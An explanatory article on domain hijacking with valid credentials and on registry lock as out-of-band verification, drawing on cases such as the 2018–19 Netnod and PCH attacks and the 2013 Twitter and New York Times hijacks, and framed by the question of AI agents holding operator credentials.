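# Out-of-band verification of high-consequence AI agent actions, with evidence from domain hijacking

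## How control of a domain name is divided

Out-of-band verification is a security practice that holds a requested action until a designated person confirms it over a separate channel. Banks use it for payments, and some domain name registries use it for changes to important names. It is one answer to the question of what a recipient should check, besides a valid credential, before obeying an instruction.

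That question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools and services with little step-by-step direction. An operator credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder administer an organisation's systems, and an agent that holds one can issue the same commands as a human administrator. There is older evidence from domain names, which attackers have repeatedly taken over by using other people's credentials to send correctly authenticated instructions. Registries responded with registry lock, a block that no one can lift with a credential alone. To judge that response, readers need to know who can change a domain name, and how.

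### From registrant to root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates memorable names into the numeric addresses that computers use. Several parties share control of each name. The registrant is the person or organisation that holds it. The registrant registers and changes the name through a company called the registrar, sometimes by way of a reseller. The registry operates the authoritative database for a top-level domain, as Verisign does for .com and the Dutch foundation SIDN does for .nl. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the root, which sits above the registries and lists the top-level domains. Registrants may not know how many companies are between them and the registry. According to *Domijn* (van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026), a security study of ten popular sellers of .nl names, a reseller looks just like a registrar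 to the customer and differs only in having its contract with a registrar instead of the registry.

Adamitis, Maynor and colleagues, writing for the security firm Cisco Talos in 2019, described how an attacker can reach more domain names by gaining access at a higher level of the system. With a registrant's login, an attacker can change that one organisation's records. With the key a registrar uses to communicate with a registry, an attacker can change any name that registrar manages. A registry's own systems control a whole top-level domain. The root would be the most valuable target, but the Talos researchers knew of no case of the root servers being compromised.

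A lookup runs down the same hierarchy. Suppose a browser needs the address of www.example.com. A resolver, the software that performs lookups on the browser's behalf, first queries a root server and learns where to find the servers for .com. It then queries one of those and learns which name servers answer for example.com. Finally it queries one of these name servers and gets the address of the website. (Resolvers keep copies of recent answers, so they often skip the early steps.)

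The middle answer, the delegation, is the important one here. It is the registry's record of which name servers answer for a domain. The website's address and the mail server's name are stored on those name servers, not at the registry. The registrant, the registrar or a specialist company may run the servers, and someone with access there can edit these records without involving the registry. But the delegation determines which servers give the final answer. The RFC Editor's 2024 list of standard DNS terms defines a registry by this kind of power. Strictly speaking, the registry for a zone, which is one separately administered portion of the name space, is the party that controls the zone's contents.

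Suppose the registrant of example.com wants to replace the name server ns1.example.com with ns2.example.com. Someone logs in to the registrar's web portal and enters the new server. If the registrant bought the name from a reseller, the reseller passes the request to the registrar. The registrar's software then sends the change to the registry using EPP, the protocol specified in *Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)* (Hollenbeck, 2009). Under EPP, the software authenticates itself at the start of a session and then sends a series of commands. It may change any name for which it is the "sponsoring" client, the one authorised to manage that entry.

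*Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP) Domain Name Mapping* (Hollenbeck, 2009) gives an example of a short message that makes this change. It is an "update" command for example.com that adds ns2.example.com, removes ns1.example.com, and sets a new registrant and a new password for authorising transfers. The registry's server replies with code 1000, meaning the command succeeded, and the registry publishes the new delegation. Once stored copies of the old delegation expire, resolvers everywhere send their queries to ns2.example.com.

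The standard command contains no evidence that the registrant asked for it. The registry relies on the registrar to establish that, and the registrar relies on whoever logged in.

EPP provides ways to block a change. The usual registrar lock is the status clientUpdateProhibited, which a registrar sets on a name and which requires the registry to reject every update except one that removes the status. It guards against mistakes, but the registrar can remove it alone, and so can an intruder with the registrar's access. Hollenbeck forbids the registrar's software to alter statuses that begin with "server", and registry lock relies on this restriction. The standard also lets a registry hold a command for offline review. The registry then replies with code 1001, "action pending", and the name's entry shows that an update is waiting. Hollenbeck mentions human review as one reason for the delay.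 The protocol has therefore allowed for human review since at least 2009, but the registry decides whether to use it.

### What the delegation gives away

Whoever controls a domain's delegation controls the answers to DNS queries for that domain. An attacker who points the delegation to their own name servers can send visitors to a copy of the website and collect what they type. The attacker can also name a new mail server for the domain and receive its incoming email from then on, but this does not give them access to messages already delivered.

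Many other services use email to reset passwords, so an attacker who receives an organisation's mail can request a reset at its payroll provider or cloud host and log in with the new password. Van Hove and colleagues rank the likely impact of a domain takeover above that of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system until it stops responding, and below that of ransomware. They base this ranking on what each attack makes possible, without measuring losses, and stress that the harm varies a lot between organisations.

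An attacker who controls a domain's delegation can also obtain a TLS certificate for the domain, which lets an impostor website pass the browser's security check. A TLS certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. Before issuing one, the authority tests whether the applicant controls the name, a step called domain validation. The *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, allow several tests. The applicant can put a random value in a DNS record or in a file on the website or, for now, reply to an email sent to an address such as "admin" or "hostmaster" at the domain. The attacker can pass any of these tests because the attacker's machines now supply the DNS record, the website and the mailbox.

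The rules also require authorities to repeat most of these tests from several points on the network. This catches an attacker who diverts traffic near one of those points, but not one who changes the delegation, because every point then gets the same false answer.

Recent changes to certificate validation have, if anything, made control of the delegation more decisive. Dickson (2025), in *Voting Period Begins*, proposed withdrawing validation by email and telephone, arguing that being able to read an inbox is not the same as controlling a domain's DNS or web server. The CA/Browser Forum adopted the proposal, and the telephone methods end in March 2027 and the email methods in March 2028. The argument holds for an attacker who has broken into a mailbox, but most of the remaining tests check DNS records and web content, which a hijacker of the delegation controls.

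Since March 2026, certificate authorities have also had to check DNSSEC when they validate a domain. DNSSEC adds cryptographic signatures to a domain's DNS records so that a resolver can detect a forged answer. The registry publishes a "DS" record that identifies the correct signing key. The registrar sends that record to the registry by the same route as the name servers, so whoever can change the delegation can usually replace the DS record, or delete it so that resolvers treat the domain as unsigned, and the authority then finds nothing wrong when it checks.

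The attacker now has a genuine certificate. *ED 19-01*, an emergency directive that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent to federal agencies in January 2019, explained that this lets the attacker decrypt the redirected traffic while users see no warning. The attacker can then pass the traffic on to the real service, so that everything appears to work.

### Authentication and authority

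Consider again the change from ns1 to ns2. The registry checked that the command came from the registrar, and the registrar checked that the request came from the registrant's account. These are checks of authentication: whose credential is this? They come out the same way when a thief has the password. Authority is a separate matter: did the entitled person want this change? (Engineers use "authorisation" for a test of whether an account has permission to do something. A stolen account passes that test too.)

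The gap matters because credentials leak. Van Hove and colleagues estimate that between 2% and 8% of the .nl domains in their sample have a working password available online from an earlier leak. The estimate is rough because they combined general statistics on breaches and password reuse with a search for the domains' contact addresses in known breaches, and did not test any of the passwords.

In banking, a genuine login does not guarantee that the customer gave the order, even when nobody has stolen a password. In 2011 the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, described malware that sits between a customer and the bank during an online session. One version leaves the login alone and alters a payment or adds one of its own. This can happen even when the customer logs in from the usual computer with a correct one-time code. In its *Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*,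 the FFIEC told banks not to rely on any single control for high-risk transactions, and it listed out-of-band verification among the additional controls.

Out-of-band verification means confirming a requested action with a designated approver, before it takes effect, over a channel the requester can neither use nor alter. The approver is the person entitled to confirm or refuse the action. Their answer is binding only if it is required by the enforcement point, the system that finally carries out or refuses the action. For a delegation, this is the registry's database. If the database will accept the change without the approver's answer, a refusal given by telephone will not stop it.

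Some sources use the term more loosely. Banking Exchange's *Out-of-band puts fraud out of bounds* paraphrases earlier regulatory guidance as covering any technique that uses a different channel to verify the identity of the person who started a transaction. Verifying identity is not enough here, because the approver also has to be told what the action is. In the malware case, the bank could telephone the customer, confirm beyond doubt who was logged in, and still send the money to a thief.

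Two-factor login is the measure people most often mistake for out-of-band verification, partly because the second factor may travel over a separate channel, as when a bank sends a code by text message. The FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, which replaced the 2011 document, lists out-of-band devices among the possible factors and warns that an attacker can intercept a one-time code. Even if nobody intercepts the code, it only opens the session and does not confirm that the account holder wanted the commands sent afterwards. Implementation can also be weak. Of the ten companies that van Hove and colleagues tested, only two made a second factor compulsory, and eight did not limit wrong guesses at the code for each account. Fixing those faults would keep more thieves out, but it would not show whether the registrant wanted ns2.example.com as a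 name server.

Notification, by contrast, concerns the change itself, but it comes too late to prevent it. For most .nl names, an update goes through almost at once and the registrant gets an email about it. Under the optional .nl Control service, SIDN telephones an assigned contact first, but none of the ten companies supported the service. The FFIEC made the same distinction for changes to a business customer's account settings, calling verification before a change takes effect a preventive control and notice immediately afterwards a detective one. Email notice is also less reliable for domains because the warning may go to the hijacker if the contact address belongs to the hijacked name.

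CISA's 2019 directive relied on these two kinds of measures. Agencies had ten business days to audit their DNS records, change the passwords on accounts that could alter them and add a second factor to those accounts. They also had to watch public logs for certificates they had not requested. These were sensible steps in an emergency, and some would expose a hijack already under way. None of them required a person to confirm a change to a domain before it took effect.

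Approval by a second person comes closer, since it stops the change until someone has looked at it. But if two administrators approve changes in the same console, an intruder with full control of that console may be able to create a second account, reset the colleague's password or switch the rule off. The FFIEC's list of controls specified dual authorisation "through different access devices", which helps when malware has infected one person's computer, but not when the intruder administers the system that records both approvals.

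## Hijackings carried out with valid credentials

In December 2018 and January 2019, attackers took over domain names belonging to two organisations that keep much of the DNS running. Netnod, based in Sweden, operates one of the thirteen root name servers. Packet Clearing House (PCH), a non-profit in California, manages DNS for more than 500 top-level domains. The attackers sent well-formed commands under a registrar's login, and the registries carried them out as the protocol requires. The attackers do not seem to have broken into any registry.

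The case is unusual mainly because the victims talked about it. The journalist Brian Krebs published the fullest account on his news site, Krebs on Security (2019), after interviewing Netnod's chief executive, Lars Michael Jogbäck, and PCH's executive director, Bill Woodcock. In *A Deep Dive on the Recent Widespread DNS Hijacking Attacks*, a message to a mailing list for DNS operators, Woodcock (2019) called Krebs's article "quite good" and added that the vast majority of the other targets were in no position to speak.

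### Netnod and Packet Clearing House

The attackers used both organisations to reach other targets. In a February 2019 statement, Netnod said the attackers' goal was thought to be login details for internet services outside Sweden. The two organisations were useful because their domains contain the names of servers that answer queries about other people's domains. If a ministry has delegated its domain to a server whose name ends in woodynet.net, one of PCH's domains, a resolver has to find that server's address before it can ask about the ministry's domain. Whoever controls woodynet.net can supply a false address without changing the ministry's delegation.

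*Revisiting How Registrants Can Reduce the Threat of Domain Hijacking*, published that February by Verisign, the .com and .net registry, reported that several of the compromised domains held name servers for many top-level domains, including national ones in North Africa and the Middle East. Krebs traced the attackers' machines through records of past DNS lookups and found that they had compromised the DNS of more than 50 companies and government agencies in the last months of 2018. The targets included the mail service for government offices in the United Arab Emirates, Egypt's foreign ministry and Jordan's intelligence directorate.

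According to Woodcock, the attackers began by phishing the credentials that PCH's registrar used to send EPP commands. PCH and Netnod both had domains with Key-Systems, a German registrar, and Frobbit, a Swedish reseller of Key-Systems. Woodcock said that Key-Systems reported in early January that it believed someone had abused its EPP interface using stolen but valid credentials. Patrik Fältström, who was both Netnod's security director and a co-owner of Frobbit, said that unauthorised EPP instructions had gone from both companies to various registries. Key-Systems declined to comment, so this account comes from its customers and its reseller. Verisign, a registry operator, reached a similar view, writing that the attackers had "likely" used compromised registrar credentials and that it knew of no compromise beyond those credentials.

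PCH suffered four attacks between 13 December and 2 January. Each time, the attackers collected passwords for roughly an hour and then restored everything. An hour was enough because most smartphones check for new email continuously, and a phone that tries to log in to an impostor mail server sends that server its owner's password.

The first two of three attacks on Netnod hit servers without DNSSEC. The third, between 29 December and 2 January, hit the domain that handled Netnod's internal email, which did have DNSSEC. The attackers used their access to the registrar to switch DNSSEC off, obtained TLS certificates for two of Netnod's mail servers, and then switched it back on. They left DNSSEC on when they began diverting mail, so resolvers that checked signatures rejected the false answers. Jogbäck attributed this to luck, saying that the attackers "forgot" and could have switched DNSSEC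 off again.

On 2 January, the attackers obtained certificates for two domains that handled PCH's internal email. DNSSEC blocked the diversion for almost everyone, and most staff received no mail for about an hour. The attackers captured the passwords of two travelling employees. The employees' phones had switched to hotel DNS servers after joining hotel wireless networks, and their mail apps checked for messages before the phones returned to PCH's servers.

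PCH was paying for three commercial DNS monitoring services, but none warned it, even afterwards. Some such services check a domain's records only once a day, so they are likely to miss a change that lasts an hour. Several employees noticed the interruption to their email, but nobody thought it worth reporting. Netnod found out on 2 January through an international security group it belonged to. PCH has since set up its own system that checks its DNS several times an hour and raises an alarm at any change. This should shorten the next hijack, but the attackers would still have some minutes to collect passwords.

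"Should registries allow any EPP command to come from the registrars?" Fältström asked Krebs, adding that there would always be some weak registrars. As the protocol stood, a registry had little ground to refuse the commands, because the login was correct, the registrar was responsible for the names, and registrars send such commands all day. A lock would have given the registry a reason to refuse, but Verisign noted that the hijacked domains were not locked, and Jogbäck acknowledged that Netnod had not locked all of its domains.

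Some hijackings in this wave did not require an EPP credential. Afnic, the registry for .fr, described an attacker who logs in to the web interface of a registrar or DNS hosting company and edits the records. If the attacker changes a delegation through the registrar's website, the registrar's software sends the EPP command, and the registry has even less chance of noticing anything wrong. If the attacker only edits records at the hosting company, no check at the registry can stop the hijack.

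Researchers disagree about who was responsible. Krebs tied the attacks on Netnod and PCH to DNSpionage, a campaign against Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates that Cisco Talos had described in November 2018. Talos attributed the Netnod attack to a separate group, which it named Sea Turtle. *DNS on fire* (Mercer and Rascagnères, 2019), by two Talos researchers, presented DNSpionage as one of two actors. Hirani, Jones and Read (2019), in *Global DNS Hijacking Campaign*, saw a connection to Iran, while CrowdStrike, in *Widespread DNS Hijacking Activity Targets Multiple Sectors*, judged that it had too little information to name a country or a group. The dispute matters little for the defence, because a registry cannot tell from a valid command which intruder sent it.

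### The emergency directive

The US government acted while the details were still secret. CISA's alert *DNS Infrastructure Hijacking Campaign* (2019) warned on 10 January that attackers were using compromised credentials to redirect domains and obtain valid certificates. On 22 January, Emergency Directive 19-01 required DNS audits, new passwords, two-factor authentication and monitoring of certificate logs.

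These measures would have done little for PCH. New passwords and second factors protect a registrant's own account, but the attackers had the registrar's credential, which no registrant can change. An audit finds a false record only while it is in place, and the attackers restored PCH's records within about an hour. The certificate logs were more promising, because the attackers needed certificates and certificate authorities publish almost all of them. But an unexpected certificate appears in the log only after someone has passed the authority's test of control over the domain, by which time the hijack has begun.

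### How many other domains?

The public knew of these attacks mostly through investigations that started after someone had discovered a breach. Akiwate, Sommese and colleagues, in *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* (2022), tried to find victims from the outside, using data from January 2017 to March 2021. They reasoned that an attacker who wants to imitate a mail server must set up a machine with a valid certificate for the victim's name, and that such a machine leaves traces even when the change to the DNS is very short. Their method had five steps:

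1. They used weekly scans of the internet to map which machines presented a certificate for each of more than 22 million domains, in periods of six months.
2. They sorted the maps by how they changed. In 96.5% of cases the machines were stable, and in about 3% there was a lasting change, such as a move to a new hosting company. In 0.13%, or about 28,000 maps, a machine appeared and disappeared again within three months.
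3. They removed brief appearances that probably had an innocent explanation, such as a machine in the same country as the usual ones. They mostly kept cases where the certificate covered a sensitive name, such as one containing "mail" or "vpn". This left 8,143 domains.
4. They compared these domains with certificate logs and with records of past DNS lookups. Only 1,256 were worth examining by hand, and 28 of those had enough evidence against them to count as hijacked.
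5. They looked for other domains that had pointed to the same attackers' machines, and found 13 more.

In one hijacking, the delegation for the Kyrgyz foreign ministry's domain changed on 20 December 2020 from two name servers under infocom.kg to two under kg-infocom.ru, a name that a hurried administrator could easily misread. The next day a certificate authority issued a new certificate for the ministry's mail server, and a day later a scan found it on a machine in Russia. The false delegation lasted until 12 January.

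Akiwate and colleagues concluded that attackers had hijacked 41 domains and targeted another 24, where a suspicious machine had appeared but there was no sign of a completed hijack. Of the 41, 12 belonged to government ministries, 7 to government internet services such as shared mail, and 6 to infrastructure providers, including Netnod and PCH. The rest included police forces, intelligence services and energy companies. The attacks continued after the publicity of early 2019, and the last one was in January 2021.

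The study describes its total as a lower bound, "perhaps a severe one". Weekly scans miss machines that are online for only a few days, and records of past lookups cover only the networks where someone collects them. For just over half of the hijacked domains, those records showed the false answers on one day at most. The method also detects hijackings more easily when the victim's systems rarely change, because an odd machine then stands out. Some domains may have been wrongly counted as hijacked, since few victims confirm an attack, but for 33 of the 41 domains the attackers' machines matched addresses that earlier reports had linked to Sea Turtle.

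The researchers could see that a domain had begun to give false answers, but not whose credential the attacker had used. They also counted some domains because a mail server's address had changed, without evidence that the delegation had changed. Some of the 41 hijacks may therefore have taken place entirely at a DNS hosting company. The study shows that short, targeted hijacks of important domains were happening regularly, but it cannot show how many of them a registry could have prevented.

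A registry would struggle to pick out the bad changes by their appearance. About 650,000 domains in the data made a lasting move to new machines or networks, compared with 41 that Akiwate and colleagues judged hijacked. A registry that treated every unfamiliar host as suspicious would mostly obstruct its own customers. The researchers also had years of later data to separate the two groups, while a registry has to decide when the command arrives.

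### Cryptocurrency websites

The attackers of 2018 wanted passwords and needed to stay hidden, but more recent hijackers have often wanted money. Cryptocurrency sites suit them because a visitor can approve a transfer in seconds and usually cannot reverse it. Some of these hijackers did not have to steal a password. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that in July 2024 attackers hijacked the websites of at least a dozen organisations whose domains were registered with Squarespace. Squarespace had taken over customers from Google Domains, and many had not yet set up their new accounts. Experts told Krebs that an attacker could claim such an account by supplying an email address connected to the domain, after which Squarespace's systems treated the attacker as the customer.

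In May 2025 attackers redirected the website of Curve Finance, a cryptocurrency trading service, which later moved to a new domain name. 品傳媒's *12個DeFi網站遭DNS劫持 盜幣程式捲走約13.8萬美元* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on trade press coverage, cites the case as a precedent. The redirection shows that the domain was hijacked but not how, because a stolen customer account and a compromised registrar would both have sent visitors to the wrong site. The move to a new name suggests that the damage can last a long time, because a company in that position has to persuade its users to abandon an address they know just when they have reason to distrust a new one.

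In April 2026 an attacker took over eth.limo, a gateway to about two million websites whose names are recorded on the Ethereum blockchain. According to ForkLog's *Eth.limo Regains Domain Control After easyDNS Breach*, the attacker impersonated a member of the eth.limo team, went through the account recovery process at the registrar easyDNS, and changed the name servers. A strong password does not prevent this kind of attack, because the registrar can be persuaded to issue a new one.

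The largest recent case began on 30–31 October 2026. Visitors to at least 12 cryptocurrency sites arrived at pages containing Step Drainer, a toolkit that tricks people into approving transfers from their digital wallets. The security firm Blockaid first warned about two of the sites, Flap and Kintsu, then identified ten more. 品傳媒, citing the trade publication The Block, reported that all 12 had registered their domains through Name.com, and that about $138,000 had reached three wallets. That figure excludes losses on the Solana and Aptos blockchains.

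The response was slow for a theft of this kind. The first public warning about Flap came at 01:10 UTC on 31 October. At 04:27, Name.com replied to a post on X by asking for a completed abuse form. By 12:32, more than 11 hours after the first warning, the registrar had disabled 10 of the 12 domains.

The hosting company Vercel, which sells domain names through Name.com, later confirmed part of this account. Vercel said that the campaign had affected 10 domains linked to its platform and that Name.com had restored them all, according to Basis Desk's *Name.com Probes Domain Hijacks Targeting 10 DeFi Front Ends* (2026).

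Some affected firms have gone further in assigning blame. CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated* reported that Kintsu said the hijack happened "at the registrar level" and called it a supply-chain attack outside its control. Origami Finance pointed to domain servers connected with Vercel. Flap confirmed a DNS hijack but was still investigating whether its domain provider was involved. On 2 November, Vercel still described the root cause as unclear.

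The firms may well be right, since 12 victims with the same registrar and the same malicious toolkit suggest a common weakness. But visitors would have seen the same thing whether an intruder used Name.com's internal tools, a reseller's access or a series of separate customer accounts. "Registrar level" also leaves open whether the attackers changed the delegations, which a registry could have blocked, or edited records on name servers that the registrar ran for its customers.

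Days later, on 10 November, attackers also hijacked across.to, the address of Across Protocol, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Stone's *Across Protocol Domain Hijack Drains Wallets on Real Site* (2026) cited a security firm's estimate of nearly $350,000 in losses, which Across had not confirmed. Across said the attacker had deceived its registrar, Namecheap, according to EconoTimes' *Across Says Attack Targeting Namecheap Led to Domain Takeover* (2026).

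### What each kind of access exposes

Besides customers' logins and the registrar's EPP credential, a hijacker can target the tools that a registrar's staff use, which may give access to every account the registrar has. Akiwate and colleagues quote a US indictment that describes such a break-in. According to the indictment, in August 2013 one member of a Chinese intelligence operation sent another a news report on how the Syrian Electronic Army, the hackers who redirected the New York Times and Twitter that month, had broken into a registrar's systems. In December, the conspirators allegedly used the same method to break into the same registrar and hijack another company's domains.

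The table below counts only the domains that an attacker could change directly. If one of them contains name servers for other domains, as PCH's did, many more are at risk.

| Stolen power | Domains exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant account | All the names in that account, often those of a single organisation | eth.limo, 2026 (ForkLog); at least a dozen organisations at Squarespace, 2024 (Krebs on Security) |
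| Registrar staff access | Up to every name the registrar manages, under any top-level domain, depending on what its tools let staff change | The registrar break-in of December 2013, as alleged in the indictment (Akiwate and colleagues) |
| Registrar EPP credential | Every unlocked name the registrar manages at the registry that accepts the credential | PCH and Netnod, 2018–19 (Krebs on Security) |

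## How registry lock works and what it has stopped

An intruder who holds a registrar's EPP credential can change every name the registrar manages at that registry, except those under registry lock. The registry locks a name by setting status codes that make its database refuse changes to that name. Registry staff may remove those codes only by following a manual procedure that includes a check outside the normal EPP channel.

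### Client codes and server codes

Every domain name has at least one status code, which anyone can read in WHOIS, the public lookup service for registrations. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* divides the codes into client codes, which registrars set, and server codes, which registries set. Three pairs of codes matter for hijacking.

| Request | Registrar lock | Registry lock | What an attacker could do with the request |
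|---|---|---|---|
| Update | clientUpdateProhibited | serverUpdateProhibited | Replace the name servers |
| Transfer | clientTransferProhibited | serverTransferProhibited | Move the name to another registrar and change it from there |
| Delete | clientDeleteProhibited | serverDeleteProhibited | Take the name out of service and perhaps register it afresh once the registry releases it |

The two codes in each pair block the same request, but a registrar can remove only its own. In the draft *Registry Lock Extension for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)*, Wisser (2021) proposed a way to automate the lock and noted that EPP by itself offers no protection once someone has broken in.

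Verisign considers a .com name locked at the registry only if all three server codes are present. But the codes do not prove that the registrant bought a lock. ICANN notes that registries also set them during legal disputes, and according to *UK EPP Status Fields*, a guide for registrars from the .uk registry Nominet, they appear on domains under investigation for abuse. The codes show that the database will refuse a change, but not whom the registry would telephone before allowing one.

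### One forged command

Suppose an intruder has stolen the EPP credential of example.com's registrar. They log in to the registry and send an update that replaces ns1.example.com with a name server they control.

If the name has no lock, the registry replies with code 1000, "Command completed successfully", and publishes the new delegation.

If the name has only a registrar lock, the registry rejects the update. The intruder then sends another update that removes clientUpdateProhibited, receives code 1000, and sends the first update again. This time it succeeds, so the lock has delayed the intruder by only a few seconds.

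If the name has a registry lock, the registry returns EPP error 2304, "Object status prohibits operation". If the intruder then tries to remove serverUpdateProhibited, the registry returns another error, because a registrar's software cannot alter a server code. serverTransferProhibited also blocks a transfer to another registrar, so no command available to the registrar will change the delegation.

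The credential is equally valid in all three cases. The registry does not have to recognise the thief, because it refuses both the thief and the honest registrar, who must have the lock lifted by other means.

### Verisign's telephone call

For a .com name, Verisign requires a request from a particular person at the registrar and then a telephone call. A change goes through these steps:

1. The registrant asks its registrar for the change.
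2. An authorised individual at the registrar asks Verisign to unlock the name.
3. Verisign telephones that individual, who has to give a personal security phrase.
4. Verisign removes the server codes.
5. The registrar sends the change as an ordinary EPP update.
6. Verisign restores the codes.

A stolen EPP credential is useful only at the fifth step. While the lock is off, the name is as exposed as any other, so the sixth step should follow quickly. Verisign describes the call as an "out-of-band" step that helps protect against automation errors and compromised systems. An intruder who has taken over the registrar's software cannot answer the employee's telephone or recite the phrase, unless the registrar has stored the phrase on those systems or routed its calls through them.

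Verisign calls only the registrar. It learns that a known employee of the registrar wants the name unlocked, and it relies on the registrar to have established that the registrant wants the same thing. Wittenburg's *Registry Locking*, a 2025 white paper from Markmonitor, a registrar that sells registry locks, calls the .com procedure a "triple handshake" between the registrant, the registrar and Verisign, but Verisign does not speak to the registrant.

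An attacker who fools the registrar's staff may therefore still succeed. If someone deceived the registrar of a locked .com name, as the hijacker of eth.limo deceived easyDNS, and then asked for new name servers, an employee might call Verisign, give the correct phrase and have the lock removed. A dishonest employee could also do this deliberately. Catching the impostor depends on the registrar's own checks, which the lock does not change.

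Even so, the lock makes the attack much harder to do in bulk. With an EPP credential alone, an intruder could redirect thousands of unlocked names with a script. To redirect locked names, the intruder has to get a person to make a request and take a call, and each request gives that person a chance to notice something odd.

Locking only the domain may also leave it open to hijacking. If example.com uses the name server ns1.example.com, a resolver cannot find that server's address by querying the server itself, so the registry also publishes the address in a glue record. An attacker who cannot replace ns1.example.com in the delegation could instead change the address in the glue record and redirect traffic. Verisign sells separate locks for these server entries, which EPP calls hosts. A domain with two such name servers needs three locks, one for the domain and one for each host. Verisign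 can lock only hosts under its own top-level domains, so a .com name that relies on a server under another registry's top-level domain needs that registry's protection as well.

### The Dutch registry calls the registrant

SIDN runs its lock, .nl Control, differently. A locked name has the status "Limited". According to SIDN's *nl Control*, staff check every request to transfer or cancel such a name or to change its registrant, contacts or name servers, and they telephone the registrant or the registrant's agent for approval. Van Hove and colleagues add that SIDN later requires a signature before it processes anything. Serverion's *NL Domain registration and services information*, a seller's description, mentions written proof with a detailed description in addition to the call.

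Registrars sell .nl Control and normally handle all communication between SIDN and the registrant. SIDN's *Conditions for selling .nl Control services* (2023) makes one exception, which is that SIDN contacts the registrant directly when it needs approval for an update. The approver is then someone who can know whether the organisation wants new name servers. An intruder inside the registrar, or a registrar employee deceived by an impostor, cannot give approval in that person's place.

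SIDN's service covers changes to glue records (the addresses of name servers inside the domain) and DNSSEC keys only as an option. A registrant who runs ns1.example.nl without this option has much the same weakness as a .com registrant who locks the domain but not its hosts.

SIDN has considered having registrars check with registrants. In *Registry lock needs standardisation*, SIDN admitted that the many manual steps in .nl Control made it complex and slow. One proposal was for registrars to authenticate registrants, and for SIDN to require two-factor authentication when registrars logged in to its system. This would have been quicker, but the second factor would only have made SIDN surer of which registrar was asking. SIDN preferred to keep its own check on the registrant and speed it up with electronic identity documents.

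### The New York Times and Twitter in 2013

On 27 August 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, hijacked several well-known domain names registered through the Australian company Melbourne IT. The case allows a comparison between locked and unlocked names because the intruders reached both kinds on the same day, including some that belonged to the same company.

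The group began by phishing a reseller, as Melbourne IT's chief technology officer, Bruce Tonkin, confirmed in a statement quoted in eWeek's *How Did Syrian Electronic Army Take Down The New York Times?* (2013). Dark Reading's *Syrian Electronic Army Strikes Again In 'Modern-Day Defacement'* (2013) reproduced part of a message in which Melbourne IT told customers that someone had used the reseller's username and password to change the DNS records of several domain names on its account, including nytimes.com.

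Melbourne IT's systems passed the false name servers to Verisign, which published them. *What I learned during the hacking attacks of August 28, 2013* (2013), written from the newspaper's side, stresses that the attackers changed the delegation and did not need to compromise the newspaper's own DNS servers. Cloudflare, which helped with the recovery, reported in *Details Behind Today's Internet Hacks* (2013) that Melbourne IT at first seemed unable to correct the entry. Verisign restored the old name servers and put a registry lock on the domain.

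Twitter provides the closest comparison. It had registered both twitter.com and twimg.com, the domain that served its images, through Melbourne IT. According to SC Media's *Locking your website*, twitter.com had a registry lock and twimg.com did not. Bortzmeyer (2013), in *Attaques de la Syrian Electronic Army contre les noms de domaines*, published DNS and WHOIS records he saved during the attack. They show that the intruders changed the contact details of both domains, entering "SEA" as the administrator of twitter.com, but replaced the name servers of twimg.com only. Twitter's site stayed up, but many of its images failed to load.

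There is good evidence that the lock on twitter.com was already in place. A reader who commented on Domain Name Wire's *MelbourneIT the weak link as Twitter and NY Times domain names compromised* (2013) looked up Verisign's record that day. The record had the status serverUpdateProhibited and had last been updated in April.

It is less clear whether nytimes.com was locked before the attack. The same reader found a lock on that name too, but Verisign had updated the record that day, so the lock could have been new. One of Bortzmeyer's records shows the lock together with the false name servers. This could mean that an existing lock had failed, but more probably Verisign locked the record first and corrected it afterwards. Melbourne IT told eWeek that it had the registry lock the affected names once it learned of the attack, and Cloudflare also described the lock as part of the repair.

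| Domain | Registry lock before the attack | Name servers | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| twitter.com | Yes | Unchanged | Domain Name Wire; Bortzmeyer |
| twimg.com | No | Changed | SC Media; Bortzmeyer |
| nytimes.com | Probably not | Changed | eWeek; Cloudflare |
| twitter.co.uk | Not known | Changed | Bortzmeyer |
| cisco.com, mcafee.com, symantec.com | No | No sign of a change | Dark Reading |

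Melbourne IT told customers that some of the targeted names "had these lock features active and were thus not affected". It did not identify the names, and the published evidence does not show that the locks protected them. Nobody has published a log showing that Verisign rejected an update for twitter.com, so the attackers may never have sent one.

Cisco's *Syrian Electronic Army Continues Spree* pointed out that the group may have wanted to keep Twitter running because it was using the site to claim credit for the attack. Bortzmeyer, who did not yet know about the lock, wondered whether the group had run out of time. Some domains without a lock were also unharmed. HD Moore of the security firm Rapid7 told Dark Reading that cisco.com, mcafee.com and symantec.com had no lock and would have been much better targets, although he did not know whether the reseller's account could reach them.

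Registrants chose which names to lock, attackers chose which names to attack, and only a handful of names are well documented, so this evidence is weaker than a test that assigned locks at random and sent the same forged command to every name. The comparison between twitter.com and twimg.com is suggestive because the two names had the same owner and registrar, but the attackers wanted publicity and had different uses for each name.

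The main doubt is whether the attackers sent an update for twitter.com at all. If they did, the EPP standard required Verisign to reject it. Some evidence comes from February 2014, when the same group changed contact details for facebook.com and claimed to have broken into MarkMonitor, the registrar of many large brands. Domain Name Wire's *MarkMonitor allegedly hacked by Syrian Electronic Army* (2014) reported that the group's Twitter account said it had also tried to change the name servers, but the registry lock stopped it. MarkMonitor had not commented. This is only the attackers' word, but they had little reason to invent a failure.

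### Adoption and price

Few registrants use registry lock. *Registry locks*, an undated article by the Dutch registry SIDN, put the number of names under .nl Control at about 150. In December 2019, Mondaq's *The Importance Of Registry Lock* repeated that figure and gave a total of 5.8 million .nl names, which means about one in 39,000 was locked. SIDN cited an estimate that about 1% of names, or tens of thousands in the Netherlands, are too important for their holders to lose. The count is old, but van Hove and colleagues found that none of ten popular sellers supported the service, which suggests that it has not become common.

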